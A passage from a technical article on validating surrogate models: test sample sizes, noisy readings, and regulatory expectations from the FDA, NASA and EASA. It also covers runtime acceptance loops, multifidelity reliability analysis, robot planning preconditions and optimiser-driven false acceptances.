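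The test needs fewer runs if the engineer can assume that most of the core is valid. If the error model and past experience justify assuming that at most 0.2% of the core is invalid, the core contributes at most 0.18% to the total. Up to 8.2% of the margin can then be invalid without exceeding the overall limit of 1%, and 36 clean runs in the margin are enough to show that the invalid share is below 8.2%. This reduces the number of runs by almost 90%, but the result then depends on the error model.

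Stratified sampling, which divides the runs between parts of the region and weights the results by use, also helps when the engineer expects failures and wants to estimate how common they are. The most efficient share of runs for each part is proportional to

$$W_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)},$$

where $W_j$ is its share of use and $p_j$ its invalid share. If 8% of the margin and 0.05% of the core are invalid, about 57% of the runs should go to the margin. The estimate is then as precise as one from nearly four times as many ordinary random runs. The engineer has to guess $p_j$ in advance, for example from the error model, but a poor guess only makes the estimate less precise.

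Importance sampling does the same without fixed parts. The engineer draws inputs from a distribution $q(x)$ that favours doubtful inputs, and weights each failure by the ratio of its density in use, $h(x)$, to its density in the test:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I_i.$$

$I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ is out of tolerance and 0 otherwise. If half of 200 runs are in the margin, a failure in the margin has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and a failure in the core has a weight of 1.8. Three failures in the margin give an estimated invalid share of 0.3%, and one failure in the core would add 0.9 percentage points. A test with few runs in the core therefore gives an erratic estimate if the core is worse than expected.

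*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines importance sampling with active learning. One test case is a neural network that detects runways in images, with the glide-slope angle and the distance to the runway as inputs. Each run gives only a detection or a miss, so the Gaussian process predicts the probability of a miss. Each round adds one run where the Gaussian process is uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary, and one drawn from the predicted failures in proportion to how often such conditions occur in use.

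They report that their method estimates failure probabilities more accurately than other methods, with orders of magnitude fewer runs. They also say it is supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for the machine-learning components of an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, they calculate the final probability from the Gaussian process rather than from new runs of the real system, so the estimate would leave out any failure region the model has missed.

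The method also has a randomised version, which draws runs with probabilities that depend on their scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring run. Each run then has a known density $q(x)$, so the analyst can calculate its weight. The weights correct for where the runs were placed, but not for the model having been fitted to them, so a test of the finished region still needs new runs.

### Noisy readings near the tolerance

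Test readings contain noise, so the engineer will sometimes count a valid input as a failure. Suppose the tolerance is 5 °C and the noise standard deviation is 0.5 °C. If the true discrepancy is 4.8 °C, the discrepancy measured from a single reading exceeds the tolerance 34% of the time.

A few inputs of this kind can make a valid region likely to fail the test. Suppose the whole accepted region is valid, but 4% of it has absolute discrepancies spread evenly between 4 °C and 5 °C. About 0.8% of readings would then be out of tolerance, and the region would pass the 299-run test only about 10% of the time.

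Noise can also make an invalid input appear to pass. An input with a discrepancy of 5.2 °C gives a reading within tolerance about a third of the time. But if the noise is symmetric, a reading at an invalid input has at least a 50% chance of being out of tolerance. Replacing $p$ with $p/2$ in the sample-size formula therefore covers the worst case, and the test for a 1% limit then needs 598 runs instead of 299.

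Repeated readings are usually cheaper. The engineer could decide in advance to replace any reading within 1.5 °C of the tolerance, on either side, with the average of nine new readings at the same input. The noise in that average is only 0.17 °C. The rule must apply on both sides, because repeating only the apparent failures would bias the test toward passing.

### Redrawing the region after a failed test

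If an accepted region fails its test and the analyst removes the parts where the failures occurred, the new region needs new test runs, because the old ones helped to define it. The old runs are still useful, especially if they reveal a fault in the kernel or the noise model, and the analyst should add them to the data.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad region will pass. If five successive regions are each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing their own test, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the engineer can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each test after that. With no failures allowed and a limit of 1%, the first three tests need 368, 437 and 505 runs.

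It is better to define several regions before the test, from strict to lenient, and use the same runs to test them all. Suppose the engineer draws 600 random inputs from the region accepted at a risk level of 10%. The regions accepted at 1% and 2% lie inside it, so they also contain many of the runs.

| Risk level α | Test runs inside the region | Failures | Runs needed for a 1% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
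| 1% | 320 | 0 | 299 | pass |
| 2% | 480 | 1 | 473 | pass |
| 10% | 600 | 4 | 913 | fail |

The engineer starts with the strictest region, stops at the first failed test, and keeps the last region that passed, here the one at 2%. Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. The overall risk of approving a region that is more than 1% invalid stays at 5% because the engineer fixed the order beforehand. If the strictest region had failed, the engineer could not have accepted any of the others.

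More generally, NASA's handbook advises teams to set the criteria for a good enough model, and the uncertainty they will accept, at or before the start of validation. Otherwise, the results and a shortage of resources can influence what decision makers consider acceptable.

### Certifying a power-grid controller

The French grid operator RTE is installing automatic controllers to prevent power lines from overloading, for instance by limiting wind and solar production. It expects to have about 200 by 2035. To certify a controller, RTE wants to know how often a line still overloads in situations the controller should be able to manage. Simulating one scenario realistically can take minutes, and there may be millions of scenarios.

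Houdouin and Saludjian (2025), in *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators*, replace most simulations with a Gaussian process that predicts the highest load on any line as a fraction of that line's limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. The method applies the quantile rule to a decision by using the prediction if the probability of an overload is below 1% or above 99%. Otherwise, it runs the simulator and adds the result to the data.

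As wind and solar production rises, the load on a line rises too, until the controller intervenes and holds it constant. If the first few simulations are all at production levels below this kink, the Gaussian process extends the straight line upwards and predicts with high confidence that high production causes overloads. The method then stops running simulations, so the mistake goes undetected.

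As a remedy, Houdouin and Saludjian add an extra amount to the standard deviation, starting at 0.1 and shrinking by a factor of 1.2 at each step. At the start, this forces a simulation whenever the predicted load is between about 0.77 and 1.23. After 20 steps, it forces one only when the predicted load is within about 0.006 of the limit. Because the schedule is fixed, the extra amount shrinks even if the simulations have not revealed the kink.

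They tested the method on a real zone in Burgundy with 15 lines and 13 wind and solar sites, using a simple, fast simulator and 2,000 scenarios. The simulated controller always held the load at or below 0.99, so the true failure probability was zero. Both comparison methods trained a Gaussian process on 130 simulations, then used it for everything else. One chose its simulations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over each input, and the other by Bayesian active learning.

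| Method | Estimated failure probability | Scenarios simulated | Scenarios misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 8.1% | 6.5% | 12.80% |
| Bayesian | 0.9% | 6.5% | 4.65% |
| Extra uncertainty | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0.34% |

The new method made far fewer mistakes, though it also used about 76 more simulations. The test was demanding in one respect, because whenever the controller intervened, the load could be only 0.01 below the limit. Classifying such a case confidently required a Gaussian-process standard deviation below about 0.004.

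The misclassification rates are known only because the simulator was fast enough to check every scenario. With a realistic simulator, RTE would need to audit a random sample of the scenarios that the Gaussian process had decided. Houdouin and Saludjian consider random simulations and reject them as a waste of time, since most scenarios are harmless. That is a good reason not to train the model on random scenarios, but an audit is for estimating the model's error rate. A random check of 29 scenarios would have found an error in the Latin hypercube model about 98% of the time. If an audit of 299 scenarios found no errors, it would rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, whether there were thousands of scenarios or millions.

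### What engineering rules require

Engineers in regulated industries also have to persuade a reviewer. The rules and guidance for medical devices, spaceflight and aviation generally call for the engineer to state what the model is for, show that the validation covers those conditions, and provide stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. They give much less detail about how accurate a model must be.

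The main standard for medical devices is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), which covers physics-based models. The 2018 edition is still current. The FDA's guidance on simulation, final since November 2023, follows the same approach but accepts a wider range of evidence. According to the FDA, V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers validate a model with planned, well-controlled bench tests, while the guidance also allows evidence from living subjects and patient populations.

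The FDA illustrates how to match evidence to risk with three grades for the number of test samples. The lowest is a single sample, the middle is several samples but too few to be statistically relevant, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. A manufacturer chooses the target grade based on the risk assessment. The FDA's slides do not specify how many samples are statistically relevant, but a manufacturer can use the binomial formula to justify a number.

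The guidance excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models, and it covers only the first-principles part of hybrid models. The FDA classes a machine-learning model trained on physics-simulation results as a hybrid, so the guidance applies to the simulation but not to the surrogate that replaces it. The guidance also does not specify the technical details of a credibility assessment or the level of credibility a submission needs.

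For drugs, the FDA published a draft in January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes its seven-step, risk-based process for assessing whether a model's output is credible for a particular context of use. In mid-2026, the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the document, along with ten principles of good AI practice from January 2026 that the FDA developed with the European Medicines Agency.

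### Domains of validation at NASA

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) comes closest to an accepted region. It requires a record of the domain of validation, the region enclosing all inputs for which the model's results compare favourably with the reference. Anyone who uses the model outside that domain must attach a warning to the results, stating which limit was exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences are likely to be. The standard is mandatory only where a NASA programme or contract adopts it, though NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions.

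NASA's handbook, approved in February 2026, states that machine-learning surrogates used for critical decisions need the same credibility and risk evaluation as other models. It also distinguishes agreement at a single input, which it calls point validation, from agreement over a domain. To establish a domain, the engineer varies the inputs and compares the model with the reference at each point. But a region that encloses all the successful points can also enclose failures between them. In the earlier example with four equal readings, a simple boundary around the tested points would include the 8 °C peak at 4,000 rpm. An error model with a reasonable length-scale can reveal such failures, and a random test can show how much they matter.

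NASA's standard lets engineers report uncertainty to decision makers as a numerical estimate, a description in words, or a clear statement that no estimate is available. NASA requires projects to record their acceptance criteria but does not prescribe the levels they must reach or the method they use. The handbook gives "99 percent confidence that the error is less than 1 percent" only as an example of a demanding criterion.

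### Aviation rules in progress

European aviation rules on machine learning are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. A September conference paper by EASA (2026) lists the November 2025 proposal among the agency's recent work, but not the second. EASA's more detailed technical guidance was also still a draft, open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

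According to EASA's conference paper, there should be evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", including under abnormal and edge-case conditions. The effort should match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies every output of a software tool, the tool may not need formal qualification. By that reasoning, a surrogate used only to suggest designs for later simulation needs much less evidence than one whose predictions replace the simulation.

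The paper gives no numerical error limit and does not mention Gaussian processes or misclassification probabilities. NASA and the FDA also leave the choice of method to the engineer. An engineer can therefore include a Gaussian-process validity map in a submission, but the map has no special status, and the engineer has to explain why it is suitable.

### Writing the claim

The quantities in this kind of validation correspond closely to what reviewers want to see.

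| What a reviewer looks for | What the engineer can provide |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The decision the surrogate supports, the tolerance ξ and the expected distribution of inputs |
| Domain of validation | The accepted region, with the risk level α and a map of the reference runs |
| Criteria set in advance | A dated record of ξ, α, the permitted invalid share and the number of permitted failures |
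| Evidence in proportion to risk | A smaller permitted invalid share where errors do more harm, such as 1% instead of 5% |
| Uncertainty | The binomial upper limit from the test, and calibration checks on the error model |
| Limitations | Conditions and product variants that the tests did not include |

For the motor, a claim might read: "On motor A, within the accepted region, the surrogate's predicted temperature differs from the true value by more than 5 °C in less than 1% of driving conditions, with 95% confidence, based on 299 random tests without a failure." The engineer should attach the distribution of driving conditions. The engineer should also keep this claim separate from any that depend on the error model, such as the probability of invalidity at a particular speed, so that a reviewer who distrusts Gaussian processes can still accept the test result.

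## Using a surrogate only where it is accepted

After an accepted region has passed its tests, software can check whether each new input lies inside it and use the surrogate only for those that do. For other inputs, the software runs the reference, switches to a safer way of operating or gives no answer. This can save most of the reference runs when the inputs do not depend on the surrogate's predictions. The method is less reliable when a planner or an optimiser chooses the inputs.

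### The operating loop

For each new input, the software follows the same steps:

1. Calculate the surrogate's output, and the error model's predicted discrepancy and standard deviation.
2. Apply the acceptance rule, along with any distance test.
3. If the input passes, use the surrogate's output.
4. If it fails, run the reference, switch to a safer mode or return no answer.
5. If the reference ran, store the observed discrepancy.

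The choice in step 4 depends mainly on how long the user can wait. A design study can wait several minutes for a simulation. A moving car can't wait for its magnet-temperature reference, which is an instrumented motor on a test bench. Its controller would have to lower the current limit instead, which would reduce the driver's power. The risk threshold for returning to the surrogate should also be lower than the threshold for leaving it. Otherwise, the current limit would jump up and down when the operating point hovers near the edge of the accepted region.

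The stored discrepancies can improve the error model, but refitting it also changes the accepted region, which then needs a new test before use.

The loop runs the reference only at rejected inputs, so it never finds a false acceptance. The remedy, as with the power-grid controllers, is to also run the reference at a small random share of the accepted inputs.

### What the loop costs

Let $a$ be the share of inputs that the rule accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted inputs where the surrogate is out of tolerance. As before, $C$ is the price of a reference run and $D$ the damage from relying on an invalid surrogate. If the surrogate and the error model together cost $c_S$ per input, the expected cost per input is

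$$c_S + (1-a)\,C + a\,q\,D.$$

Take the earlier invented prices of €500 for a bench test and €5,000 for a ruined motor, and let $c_S$ be €1. An engineer who approves operating points for customers might compare three acceptance rules:

| Rule | Inputs accepted | Accepted inputs that are invalid | Cost of reference runs | Expected damage | Total per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | €200 | €15 | €216 |
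| Moderate | 80% | 2% | €100 | €80 | €181 |
| Lenient | 95% | 6% | €25 | €285 | €311 |

All three rules are cheaper than testing every point for €500, but the lenient rule, which accepts the most inputs, does not have the lowest cost. It accepts 15% more of all inputs than the moderate rule, and about 27% of those additional inputs are invalid, far above the 10% risk level that these prices imply.

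The engineer also has to pay for the runs used to build and test the map. If there were 300 of these bench tests, they cost €150,000. The moderate rule saves €319 per input, so it recovers that sum after about 470 inputs. If the surrogate will be used for only 200 inputs, testing every one on the bench would be cheaper.

Random checks are affordable but slow to reveal a problem. Checking 1% of accepted inputs under the moderate rule adds €4 per input. If 2% of accepted inputs are invalid, these checks would find the first false acceptance after about 6,250 inputs on average. Checking 10% would reduce that to 625 inputs but add €40 per input. A sensible compromise is to check often at first and less often once the results have been good for a while.

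### Switching between cheap and expensive simulations

The loop has greatly reduced the computation needed for reliability analysis, where an engineer wants the probability that an output exceeds a failure threshold $t$. In *Active Learning with Multifidelity Modeling for Efficient Rare Event Simulation*, Dhulipala, Shields and colleagues (2021) run a low-fidelity model at every sampled input and correct its output with a Gaussian process fitted to the difference between the high-fidelity and low-fidelity models. They then calculate $U$, here the distance between the corrected prediction and $t$ divided by the standard deviation of the correction. If $U$ is at least 2, the usual limit in AK-MCS, the program accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it runs the high-fidelity simulation and refits the correction.

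This check can go badly wrong when failures are very rare. In a model of water flow through a borehole, failures occur in about 2.8 of 100,000 cases, so the early samples were all far from the threshold. Every $U$ was therefore above 2, so the program stopped running the full model, the correction never improved, and the estimated failure probability was zero.

Dhulipala and colleagues avoid this by using subset simulation, which approaches the threshold in stages and writes a small probability as a product of larger ones, such as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 for a failure probability of 2 in 10,000. The program calculates $U$ relative to each stage's own intermediate threshold. Some samples are always close to the current threshold, so the program keeps running the expensive model where the surrogate needs more data.

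Dhulipala, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Estimation of an Advanced Nuclear Fuel using Coupled Active Learning*, applied the method to TRISO fuel. Each TRISO particle is less than a millimetre across and has a fuel kernel inside several protective layers. A particle fails when its silicon carbide layer cracks, which happens to between one in a million and one in a thousand particles. The detailed two-dimensional simulation takes about four minutes on ten processors. The table shows results from both papers.

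| Problem | Cheap model | Samples | Expensive runs | Estimated failure probability | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in a box | Simplified flow equations | 60,000 | 997 | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| Borehole | Neural network | 200,000 | 1,147 | 2.9 in 100,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| Fuel particle | Neural network | 21,500 | 212 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| Fuel particle | One-dimensional simulation | 21,500 | 190 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |

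The program ran the expensive model for fewer than 2% of the samples in every case. Random sampling alone could explain the differences from the comparison values. For the fuel particle, running the detailed simulation on every sample would have taken about 60 days, while the program's 212 runs took 14 hours. The fluid example is also encouraging because the correction made up for the simplified equations' poor match to the full ones at high speeds, where the failures occurred.

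The last two rows show why $c_S$ matters. The one-dimensional simulation is a better low-fidelity model than the neural network because it includes some of the physics, so it needed 22 fewer high-fidelity runs, which saved about an hour and a half. But running it on 20,000 samples at 11 seconds each added about 61 hours. The neural network's predictions are almost instantaneous, so it was a much better choice overall.

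Some reported savings look larger than they are. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) reports a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000 from roughly 50 runs of the full model, and compares this with 30 million runs of plain random sampling. However, the estimate had a relative standard error of about 10%, which plain sampling would reach with about half a million runs. The saving is still about ten-thousandfold.

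An engineer may have several fast models and not know which is best. Chakroborty, Dhulipala and colleagues (2022), in *General multi-fidelity surrogate models*, combine such models, using a separate Gaussian process to correct each one. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, describe active-learning methods that choose both the next input and which model to run on it.

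Their review also covers methods that need no acceptance rule. If the goal is an average over many inputs, a cheap model is useful as long as it rises and falls with the expensive one, even if it is wrong everywhere. Suppose a motor surrogate is always about 8 °C too low. With a tolerance of 5 °C, it is invalid at every input. But if it averages 93 °C over 100,000 operating points, and 100 reference runs show it is 8 °C too low on average, then 101 °C is a good estimate of the true average, although the surrogate still could not be relied on to protect a particular motor.

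### Accepting a surrogate because it gives the same decision

The check on $U$ does not limit the size of the error. It allows a large error far from the threshold and almost none close to it, because only the classification as failed or safe matters. The *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* of Raheleh Biglari and Joachim Denil applies the same idea to validity itself. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the rule that turns a model's output into a decision, the valid region is

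$$V_{\mathcal{D}} = \{x \in X : \mathcal{D}(f_S(x)) = \mathcal{D}(f_R(x))\}.$$

For numerical decisions, such as a steering angle, the two decisions only have to be within a set distance of each other.

A decision-based definition can be more lenient or stricter than a tolerance on the output. Suppose the tolerance for the motor is 10 °C, as before, and the controller starts to reduce the current at 140 °C. If the surrogate's output is 90 °C and the true temperature is 110 °C, the surrogate is out of tolerance, but the controller is still correct not to reduce the current. If the output is 139 °C and the true temperature is 141 °C, the surrogate is well within tolerance but leads to a different decision than the true temperature would, although a harmless one.

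The same error model can serve both definitions. When the surrogate's output is below the threshold, the probability that the reference is above it is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{f_S(x)-\mu(x)-t}{\sigma(x)}\right).$$

Suppose the surrogate's output is 130 °C, the predicted discrepancy is −4 °C and its standard deviation is 3 °C. If the surrogate counts as invalid when the true temperature exceeds 140 °C, the probability of invalidity is 2.3%. Under a stricter definition, which allows an error of at most 5 °C, the probability is about 37%. An engineer who tolerates a 10% risk would accept the surrogate under the first definition and reject it under the second.

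Biglari and Denil search for the conditions under which the surrogate and the detailed model lead to the same decision, without using an error model. Their example is a system that decides when a car on a three-lane highway should change lanes. The detailed model simulates a controller for each surrounding vehicle, while the surrogate assumes that each vehicle keeps a constant acceleration. For each of six surrounding cars, a binary search looks for the position at which the two models begin to agree on the lane change. The program then does the same for speed at each accepted position, and for acceleration at each accepted speed.

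A binary search can find a boundary to within 1 m over a range of 160 m in about eight comparisons instead of 160. But it works only if validity changes once along each input. For example, it assumes that once the models agree about a car at some distance ahead, they will agree about it at every greater distance.

Suppose the models disagree only when the other car is between 120 m and 140 m ahead. A search from 30 m to 190 m first tries 110 m and finds agreement. It then looks only at shorter distances, finds agreement at each, and accepts the whole range.

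This pattern is probably common, because two models usually disagree near the point where the decision changes and agree on both sides of it. In the paper's example, taken from earlier work, a machine that cannot brake safely at 15,220 kg on a 19-degree slope will also fail if it is heavier or the slope is steeper. That reasoning holds within one model's results, but it does not show that two models agree. Both may predict safe braking for light machines and failure for heavy ones, but disagree about machines of intermediate weight.

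Biglari and Denil acknowledge that they cannot generalise from one case study. They show the resulting region but do not report how often the two models disagree inside it, though they could have measured this with a few hundred random comparisons.

A decision-based definition makes sense when the surrogate serves one fixed decision rule and every wrong decision matters. For most other uses, a tolerance is the better default because it still applies when the rule changes and several applications can share the same map. A decision-based definition can also accept a surrogate that agrees with the detailed model by luck. For example, a surrogate that always recommended staying in lane would count as valid wherever the detailed model recommends the same.

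### Requesting new quantum calculations

Materials scientists use a version of the loop that retrains the surrogate during the simulation. The reference is a quantum-mechanical calculation of the forces between atoms, which is too slow for simulating many atoms over long times. The surrogate is an interatomic potential, a model trained on those calculations to predict the forces. When the simulation reaches an arrangement of atoms where the potential's uncertainty is above a threshold, the program runs a new quantum calculation and adds the result to the training data.

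In principle, a Gaussian process's variance can trigger the calculation, but many programs use other measures. *Model accuracy and data heterogeneity shape uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (Shuang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them on tungsten. One is the disagreement among six separately trained potentials. The other, D-optimality, measures how far a new atomic environment lies outside a set of reference environments.

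Both measures were well calibrated when the training data were fairly uniform. When the data mixed very different structures, such as slightly stretched crystals and small clusters with free surfaces, both underestimated the errors and were worse at recognising unfamiliar structures. A single length-scale causes a similar problem for a Gaussian process fitted to both a smooth and a rough region. This sensitivity to mixed data is a serious weakness for this kind of loop, because each new calculation tends to make the training data more varied and could therefore make the uncertainty measure less reliable.

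Shuang and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing the training data into clusters of similar structures and applying D-optimality within each cluster. This made the method much better at detecting unfamiliar environments in mixed data.

A more accurate potential also gave uncertainties that followed the errors more closely. However, increasing the number of functions in the potential from 15 to 945 greatly reduced the error on the training data but hardly changed the error on unfamiliar defects. Uncertainty about forces was a much better guide to the actual error than uncertainty about energy, so the choice of which one triggers the calculation also matters.

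Researchers do not agree on the threshold either. Shuang and colleagues cite studies that use 0.2 to 0.4 electronvolts per ångström, and others that use 1 to 2. They set theirs from the training errors, at the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. If those quartiles were 0.02 and 0.06, the threshold would be 0.12. This threshold adapts to each potential but, like a tolerance set from observed errors, it does not depend on how much error is acceptable in the application.

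Gaussian processes have had a different difficulty in this field. Chemists use them to speed up the search for saddle points, the high-energy arrangements that atoms pass through during a reaction. In the thesis *Efficient Exploration of Chemical Kinetics*, Goswami (2025) says that researchers have called such methods promising for almost a decade, but that computing overhead and numerical instability cancelled the time they saved. In other words, $c_S$ was too high. To address this, Goswami combines a more compact description of the atoms with targeted sampling, and reports state-of-the-art performance in large benchmarks.

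### Model preconditions for robots

A robot plans by predicting what each possible action would do. Roboticists call the accepted region a model precondition. It is the set of states and actions where the predictive model is accurate enough, and the planner discards any step outside it.

In *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022) give a robot several models, from simple formulas to a slow physics simulator. For each step, the planner uses the fastest model accepted for that step. If none is accepted, it leaves the step out of the plan. It can also postpone steps that need a slow model and explore the others first, so it may reach the goal with little use of the simulator.

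In that work, a neural network predicts each model's error. Its training penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because an underestimate can lead the robot to drop a rod where it can't retrieve it, while an overestimate only makes the planner too cautious. The network predicts the size of the error, not just whether it is acceptable, so the same network can serve tasks with different tolerances.

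LaGrassa and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process in their 2024 work and let the robot choose its own training runs. The planner uses the margin rule, $\mu + \beta\sigma < d_{\max}$, but β rises during training. In round $j$ of $J$,

$$\beta_j = \frac{4}{1+\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(j-\tfrac{J}{2}\right)\right)} - 2.$$

With 20 rounds, β starts near −2, passes 0 in round 10 and ends near 2. A negative β makes the rule optimistic, so it can accept a step whose predicted error is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the predicted error is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The rule accepts the step in the first round because 0.15 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.05, which is below the limit, but rejects it by round 10. The robot therefore tries doubtful actions while it is learning and avoids them later. This is reasonable when a failure spills some water, but not when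 it could destroy a motor.

They tested the method in three scenarios:

- In a simulated grid world, the robot slips backwards when it moves sideways over ice, but its model ignores the ice.
- In a simulated plant-watering task, the model is a neural network trained without a plant and with a wider pouring container.
- On a real robot watering a plant, the model is a simple rule. It assumes that tilting the pourer beyond 130 degrees releases 15 mL, all of which lands in the container if the pourer is above it.

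The real robot succeeded if 15 mL reached the container and it spilled no more than 5 mL. LaGrassa and colleagues report an improvement of about 80% after only four real trajectories of about three minutes each. The learned map accepted pouring from above the container but below the leaves, which makes physical sense. The 80% figure is rough because they tested only five problems per round. The real task was also simple enough that the Gaussian process could use the robot's action as its only input.

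Classifying steps accurately is not enough for planning. In one comparison, a variant trained on random actions classified both valid and invalid steps accurately but never found a plan that reached the goal, because it had too little data about the steps the task required. A plan needs an unbroken chain of accepted steps, so a classifier can accept 95% of the valid steps and still be useless if the missing 5% includes the only way past the leaves. Recall over the whole domain does not measure this, so the engineer should also report how often the planner finds a plan and how often the plan works.

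### Errors along a trajectory

Planning has a further difficulty that single predictions do not. The model's output for one step becomes the input for the next, so errors can build up. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\xi$, and multiplies any existing error by $L$. After $T$ steps, the total error can reach

$$\xi\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1},$$

or $T\xi$ if $L$ is exactly 1. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C per step and 20 steps, the limit is 2.5 °C for $L = 0.8$, 10 °C for $L = 1$ and 29 °C for $L = 1.1$. A motor temperature usually belongs to the first case because extra heat leaks away. A robot balancing an object belongs to the last. An engineer who knows how much error is acceptable at the end of a trajectory can use the formula in reverse to set the tolerance for each step.

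The errors also affect the acceptance rule. By the tenth step, the predicted state may differ from the true one, so the error model may calculate the risk for a state the robot is not in. The predicted state could be well inside the accepted region while the true state is outside it.

Even if the predicted states are right, the risk accumulates over the steps of a plan, as it does over the points of a region. With 20 independent steps and a 2.3% risk at each, the chance that at least one is out of tolerance is 37%.

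The best remedy is to measure the true state during the trajectory and plan again from there. LaGrassa and Kroemer do part of this by building plans from long actions, such as picking up a rod, during which a simple controller corrects small errors. The error model then only has to predict the errors that the controller can't correct. LaGrassa and colleagues also got slightly better results by giving later steps less weight when choosing training runs, because the robot may never reach those steps.

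### Why optimisers find false acceptances

A random input has only a small chance of being falsely accepted. But an optimiser compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best prediction, and a large error in the favourable direction makes a poor candidate look excellent.

Suppose an optimiser picks the design with the lowest predicted cost from 1,000 accepted designs. Their true costs average 100 with a standard deviation of 5. For 990 of them, the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 are false acceptances, with an error standard deviation of 20. If the true costs and errors are normally distributed, the lowest predicted cost among the 990 will be about 84, and that design's true cost will be about the same. The lowest predicted cost among the false acceptances will be about 68, but that design's true cost will be about 98. The optimiser will choose a false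 acceptance about 90% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the designs.

Random tests are therefore weak evidence about an optimiser's final choice. A region that passed with less than 1% invalid could still produce the result above. An engineer should always run the reference on the chosen design, add the result to the data and repeat the search if the surrogate was wrong there. Simultaneous confidence over the whole region also helps because it limits the chance that the region contains any false acceptance for the optimiser to find.

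Planners have the same tendency, because a planner that cannot find a valid route keeps searching, and the first route it finds may depend on a false acceptance. In the icy grid world, the variant trained on random actions accepted too many steps in the early rounds. It found plans easily, but the robot often failed to reach the goal when following them.

### Requiring validity only along the flight path

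In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when an optimiser uses a surrogate without safeguards. They design a small glider's wing and control movements together so that it can glide far, land in a short distance or perch. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, is a neural network trained on results from XFoil, a standard program for calculating the air flow around wing sections. NeuralFoil is about a thousand times faster than XFoil and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which falls for shapes and conditions unlike its training data.

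They ran the short-landing design with and without a limit on this confidence:

| | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 192 | 160 |
| NeuralFoil's confidence | 0.97 | almost 0 |
| Median error compared with XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave a result |

Without the limit, the predicted cost was 17% lower, but this improvement was an artefact of the surrogate. The wing was impossible because its upper surface crossed its lower surface, and XFoil failed to find a solution at 92% of the operating points near the flight path.

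Affinita and colleagues update the conditions under which the surrogate has to be valid as the wing design changes. For each new shape, they calculate the best flights, find the combinations of wing angle and air speed that those flights pass through or near, and require a confidence of at least 0.6 only at those points. NeuralFoil has already evaluated these points for the flight calculation, so the check takes almost no extra time. Requiring this confidence under every flight condition would rule out good wings because of conditions that the glider never meets. A set of conditions chosen in advance could miss some that it does meet, because each new wing shape changes how the glider flies.

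With this limit in place, the average gliding distance, as calculated with XFoil, rose from 24 m for the initial wings to 60 m for the optimised ones. All the flights were simulated, and NeuralFoil was trained on XFoil data, so these results don't show how a real glider would perform. The confidence is not a probability, and a value of 0.6 does not correspond to any particular tolerance or risk level.

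The method needs only a number that indicates validity, so a Gaussian-process error model could supply one. An engineer would require the probability of invalidity to be at most α at every point near the flight path, with a small α because a flight has many points. The final design still needs a check with the reference, but that is a small job because the four landing flights used to judge a design have only about 400 points in total, whereas the optimisation needs about ten million evaluations of the wing's aerodynamics.
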